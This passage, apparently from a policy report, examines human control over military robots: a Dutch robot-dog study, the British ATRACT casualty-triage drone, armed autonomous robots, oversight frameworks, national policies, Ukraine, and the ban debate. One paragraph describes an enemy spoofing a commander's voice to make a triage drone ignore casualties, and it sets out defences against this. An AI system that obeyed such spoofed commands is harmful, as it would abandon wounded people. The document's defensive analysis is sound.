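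The absence of civilians is a more serious weakness. The European Defence Agency lists civilians around the target among the stakeholders in its case study of an armed drone. The soldiers in TNO's study raised residents' safety and privacy, but they could only guess what would frighten people in a town like the one in Maresland. For instance, a family might not open the door to a machine shaped like a dog.

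Results from virtual reality are also open to doubt, because people may behave differently around a real machine. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) describes a way to check this. The researchers ran the same security scenario with robots in real buildings and in a digital copy based on the building plans. They matched the robots' speed and patrol patterns across the two settings, and set each participant's virtual walking speed to that person's real pace, measured over six metres. They also varied the order of the trials between participants.

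A stronger robot-dog study could use the same arrangement to compare two designs, one that requests approval at every step and one for which soldiers make more of the decisions beforehand. Researchers would count the victims each team missed, the homes it entered without good reason and the wrong decisions it made. People from places where foreign troops have operated would help write the scenario and judge the recordings. The researchers would need about 120 soldiers per design, each making one decision, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in wrong decisions from 30 to 15 per cent. They would need fewer if every soldier tried both designs.

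Later Dutch work has addressed parts of the problem. TNO's *Meaningful human control in defence applications* mentions a prototype system for delegating tasks between people and robots, and a laboratory test that measures the degree of human control. In the 2025 search-and-rescue experiment, van den Bosch, Akrum and others examined how people and a robot learn together. But nobody seems to have published a second round of the robot-dog study with the revised requirements, which is the most important step in an iterative method.

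### A British drone for finding the wounded

ATRACT, short for "A Trustworthy Robotic Autonomous system to support Casualty Triage", is a British project to build a drone that helps a medic decide whom to treat first. It has a budget of £850,000 and ends in 2026, according to The Engineer's *Aerial AI project aims to save lives on the battlefield*. Medics may need such help because cheap anti-aircraft missiles have made helicopter evacuation dangerous, as the war in Ukraine has shown. The drone films casualties, and sensors on the soldiers' bodies transmit their heart rate, breathing, posture and movement. Software combines the footage with the sensor data, and the medic makes the decision.

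The ATRACT team started with the five AI principles of the UK Ministry of Defence, not with a value map like TNO's. It added principles from medical ethics and turned the combined set into a list of checks. In the *ATRACT Project AI Ethics Checklist*, Lee, Kenning and colleagues ask developers to fill in a short form and then answer detailed questions. Some entries are specific enough to test: the drone must have no mode in which it acts as a lethal autonomous weapon, medics must be able to reject its information, and a badly wounded civilian should take priority over a less seriously wounded allied soldier. Others, such as "Develop a user-friendly interface", still need a norm and a numerical target.

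The rule about civilians fits poorly with the hardware, because allied soldiers can wear the sensors but civilians and enemy fighters will not have them. The software will therefore have the least information about the people most at risk of neglect. A medic would need to know that someone without a sensor sends no signal even in an emergency.

In *ATRACT*, Ahmad, Pina and colleagues (2026) report the first technical results. Their software had to distinguish four acted injuries (an arm injury, a head injury, limping, and walking then collapsing) from crawling and running. It was right 85.7 per cent of the time with video and sensors, and 71.4 per cent with video alone. These are six sevenths and five sevenths, and almost all the other scores in the paper are sevenths too, so the test may have contained only seven clips. If so, adding sensors improved the result by only one clip, and the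 true accuracy with video and sensors could be anywhere from about 42 to nearly 100 per cent.

The sensor data are also a problem because the actors were healthy school cadets, whose hearts and lungs showed no sign of injury. The researchers therefore altered the signals with a model trained on intensive-care patients' records, so that an arm injury resembled bleeding and a collapse resembled cardiac arrest. Without this alteration, the sensors did not improve the accuracy of the project's own network. If they altered the test signals in the same way, the software may have learned to recognise the alteration.

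Ahmad and colleagues also mapped which parts of the image influenced the network. For head injuries, it relied heavily on a hand raised to the head, but a soldier with a severe head wound may lie still. This kind of explanation helps engineers find a fault before a medic has to rely on the system. Ahmad and colleagues say that ATRACT remains limited for battlefield use.

*A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026) describes a harder test, in which ground and aerial robots assessed 20 simulated casualties amid fog, dust and obstacles. The scoring rules reflect a judgement about how to weigh speed against care. For severe bleeding, a system received four points for a correct answer within the time when treatment is likely to prevent death, two for a later correct answer, and none for a wrong answer or no answer, which rewards guessing. In a real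 emergency, a false alarm can send the only medic to the wrong person, so testers should deduct points for false alarms.

Dstl, the British defence laboratory, and the American research agency DARPA have studied whether people would delegate triage to AI. In trials in October 2025, according to the UK Defence Journal, researchers first assessed how participants balanced aims such as saving the most lives and favouring people because of their role or affiliation. They then configured the AI either to share those preferences or to differ from them, and asked participants whether they trusted it enough to delegate to it. Participants did not know at the time that they were judging an AI.

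Such a trial can show whether people trust a machine that shares their preferences, but not whether that trust is justified. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. A medic who favours his own side might willingly delegate triage to software that does the same, and wounded enemies would then die because the software had unlawfully put his own side first.

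Lee and colleagues add the risk of mission drift, which the robot-dog study hardly considers. A camera that finds wounded soldiers can also find healthy ones. If an army uses a medical drone for acts harmful to the enemy, the drone can lose its legal protection. Their civilian example is Spot, which was designed for inspections in dangerous places but which police forces came to use on routine patrols. In Maresland, the same kind of robot searches for victims with one team and gathers intelligence with the other. Residents who learn this may hide from the rescue robots. The army could give the rescue robots a distinct appearance and keep their footage out of the intelligence system.

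An enemy might also imitate a commander's voice and order the drone to ignore certain casualties. Lee and colleagues propose cryptographic checks on every command and fixed rules, including some on casualty priority, that no instruction can override. These rules seem to conflict with the checklist, which lets medics override the system. Designers could reconcile the two by applying the fixed rules to the drone's search and letting the medic reject its advice about treatment.

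### When the robot carries a weapon

If the army mounted a rifle on the robot dog and let its software decide when to fire, every weakness in the earlier design would become more dangerous, because nobody can reverse a fatal shot. With the unarmed robot, a soldier who receives a false report that a room is empty can send someone to look again.

The software would also need to apply the law. To respect distinction, it would have to tell a fighter from a resident holding a crowbar to free a neighbour, and recognise people who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality would be even harder to apply. If a gunman stands in front of an occupied flat, someone must weigh the danger to the family inside against the military advantage of shooting him. That advantage depends on the commander's plan, which the robot's sensors cannot detect. For example, the advantage may be small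 if the troops are about to leave the building anyway.

The unarmed robot can simply stop when it loses communications, but an armed robot presents a dilemma. If it must hold fire whenever it loses contact, the enemy can disarm it with a jammer and perhaps carry it away. If it may keep firing, nobody can intervene when a child runs into the corridor. A design team could let the robot fire only within a small area and for a few minutes after losing contact, but in a block of flats a resident could walk into that area in those few minutes. In a town, it would be better to accept that a jammer can disarm the robot.

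Designers can check such a design against *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, which divides control over a weapon into awareness, weaponeering (matching the weapon to the target and the desired effect), control of the context, predictability and accountability. The operator of a jammed robot has lost most of her awareness and can no longer change the context. Any remaining control depends on what people decided beforehand and how predictably the robot follows those decisions.

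Autonomous robots also make liability harder to assign. Under international law, a state is responsible for violations by its armed forces and may owe compensation. Convicting a person of a war crime generally requires proof of intent or knowledge, which is hard to find if an engineer, a tester and a commander each made a small mistake. A state could therefore have to pay compensation for a death even though no individual is guilty of a crime. Whether the victims can also sue the manufacturer depends on national law.

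### Oversight before, during and after use

People can owe an explanation for a death without being guilty of it. Ilse Verdiesen, Filippo Santoni de Sio and colleagues use this distinction in their 2021 Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework. They define accountability as a duty to explain one's conduct to a body that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Their framework combines three layers (the technology, the people working with it, and the institutions that govern both) with three phases (before, during and after use), giving nine parts. For an armed robot dog, those parts might look like this.

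| | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Engineers test whether the software recognises surrender | Built-in limits on area and time restrict the weapon | Investigators recover a tamper-proof log |
| People and robot | Soldiers practise losing the connection | An operator watches and can stop the robot | The unit reviews every shot, including those that hit the intended target |
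| Institutions | Lawyers review the weapon, and the minister decides where soldiers may use it | Someone outside the unit can suspend its use | Independent investigators question those involved and report to parliament |

The framework's main advantage over a narrower idea of control is its bottom row, oversight by institutions. An operator with a perfect screen and a working stop button can still carry out an unlawful policy, and only someone outside the unit is likely to challenge it. This oversight is hardest during a mission, because outsiders seldom know what is happening until it ends.

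*Ethical Oversight Under Fire* (Schipper, 2025), a master's thesis at Radboud University, uses the framework to examine the Dutch army's readiness for lethal autonomous weapons. It draws on three policy documents and eleven interviews with operational, legal and technical specialists, and identifies a weakness in every phase. Thorough legal review in advance may not be feasible, the weapons cannot reliably meet the requirements of humanitarian law when they select and attack targets, and accountability erodes in the reviews that follow.

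Schipper concludes that the framework is good at locating such gaps but does not prescribe how to close them. The thesis therefore adds the Glass Box approach, which translates abstract norms into behaviour that people can observe and audit. This works for a rule such as "do not leave the permitted area", because people can check a position log to see whether the robot obeyed. It works less well for proportionality, because no log entry shows whether the expected civilian harm was excessive. Eleven interviews are too few to represent a whole army, but more interviews would not solve this problem, because it comes from the norms themselves.

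### What governments promise

Governments disagree about which weapons are autonomous. Hepworth and colleagues quote the 2023 version of the American directive, which covers a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". According to the Asser Institute's *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or groups of targets that a human operator has selected, and a human-supervised weapon is one that people can override. The Dutch definition quoted by Schipper also requires that nobody can stop the attack after launch. An armed robot dog with a reliable stop button could therefore count as autonomous under the American definition but not the Dutch one.

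The promises about human involvement are equally flexible. The American standard of appropriate human judgement does not require a person to approve each target. Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. NATO's 2021 principles include "appropriate levels of judgment and care", clear human responsibility and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

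Under any of these policies, an army could argue that its robot may fire without approval in an empty field but not in a town. The policies therefore do little to restrain anyone until someone writes down the conditions for firing without approval, as in a moral operational design domain, and someone else has the power to enforce them.

The United Nations talks have moved towards similar language. According to Hepworth and colleagues, the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of "meaningful human control". More states can accept the new phrase, partly because it commits them to less. Hepworth and colleagues also note that China supported a ban in 2018, but only for weapons with technologically and logically implausible features. One of China's criteria was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. Few armies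 would want such a weapon, so the ban would have restricted them very little.

The group works by consensus under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, so a single state can block its conclusions. Its mandate is to formulate elements of a possible instrument, without deciding in advance whether the instrument will be binding, and to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. This year's talks could therefore produce at most a proposal, which states would still have to turn into a treaty. The General Assembly does not need consensus, but its resolutions do not bind states. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for further consultations on these weapons. Russia voted against.

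### Robots at the front in Ukraine

Armies are gaining experience with robots faster than diplomats are agreeing on rules for them. In December 2024, Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region, with ground robots and drones instead of infantry. The attack is evidence that robots can take soldiers' places in dangerous positions, but people controlled the machines remotely, so it doesn't show whether software can take over soldiers' judgement.

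In July 2025 another Ukrainian unit, the Third Assault Brigade, said that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots. Both units had an interest in advertising their success, so their accounts should be treated with caution. If the brigade's account is accurate, the Russians survived because the operators understood that they were giving up. A robot that selected its own targets would have had to recognise the surrender without an operator's help, and the frightened soldiers might not have known what signal its software was designed to detect.

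Jamming gives both sides a reason to automate the last part of a drone's flight. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. These are wartime estimates, not trial results, but an army would find even half that improvement hard to give up. As long as the pilot chooses the target first, the drone resembles a guided torpedo carrying out a human decision. But if the drone loses that target and the software is allowed to choose another, the software decides what to attack.

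### A ban or limits on use

Campaigners such as Stop Killer Robots and the Dutch peace organisation PAX want to ban lethal autonomous weapons that are not under meaningful human control. One of their better arguments, drawn from Ukraine, is that an army may sincerely promise to keep a person in charge but has a strong reason to relax the promise when jamming makes that person a handicap. A clear ban is harder to weaken than a rule about how much human control is appropriate. Many campaigners also believe that a machine that decides to kill someone violates that person's dignity, even if it makes fewer mistakes than a soldier.

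Van Diggelen and colleagues prefer limits on use to a total ban. They suggest, for example, that an army could use armed ground robots on open battlefields but not in towns, where civilians are more likely to be present. They argue that inspectors cannot detect a lack of human control as they can a forbidden chemical, because control depends on the people and the setting as well as the machine. A total ban would also sacrifice benefits, and it might be immoral to send soldiers into the line of fire because a robot failed to meet the requirement for human control in every possible setting.

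The point about inspection also weakens their own proposal, because the setting that confines a robot to open fields may be a few lines of software, which an army can change overnight. An open battlefield also contains wounded soldiers and people trying to surrender, so the problem of distinction remains even when no civilians are present.

The treaty banning anti-personnel mines gives some support to both sides. It covers any mine designed to explode when a person comes near, so it does not depend on anyone's judgement about appropriate control, and this can help a ban resist gradual erosion. The treaty made these mines disreputable even among some states that never joined. Yet in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to leave it because they feared Russia, which shows that even a simple ban can lose members when they feel threatened.

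Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the types of target and the place, duration and scale of use, and require human supervision. These rules would allow naval guns that defend against incoming missiles but prohibit robot dogs that choose which people to shoot.

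This is the strongest of the proposals, because the prohibition applies where following the law depends most on understanding people. It would still let armies use remotely controlled robots, mine-clearing machines and drones that find the wounded, which already keep many soldiers out of danger. Supporters of regulated use can reply that soldiers will die doing work that an armed robot could have done. To justify an exception for robots that target people, however, an army would have to show that its software recognises surrender and injury at least as well as soldiers do, including when opponents try to deceive it. No army seems to have published such a test.
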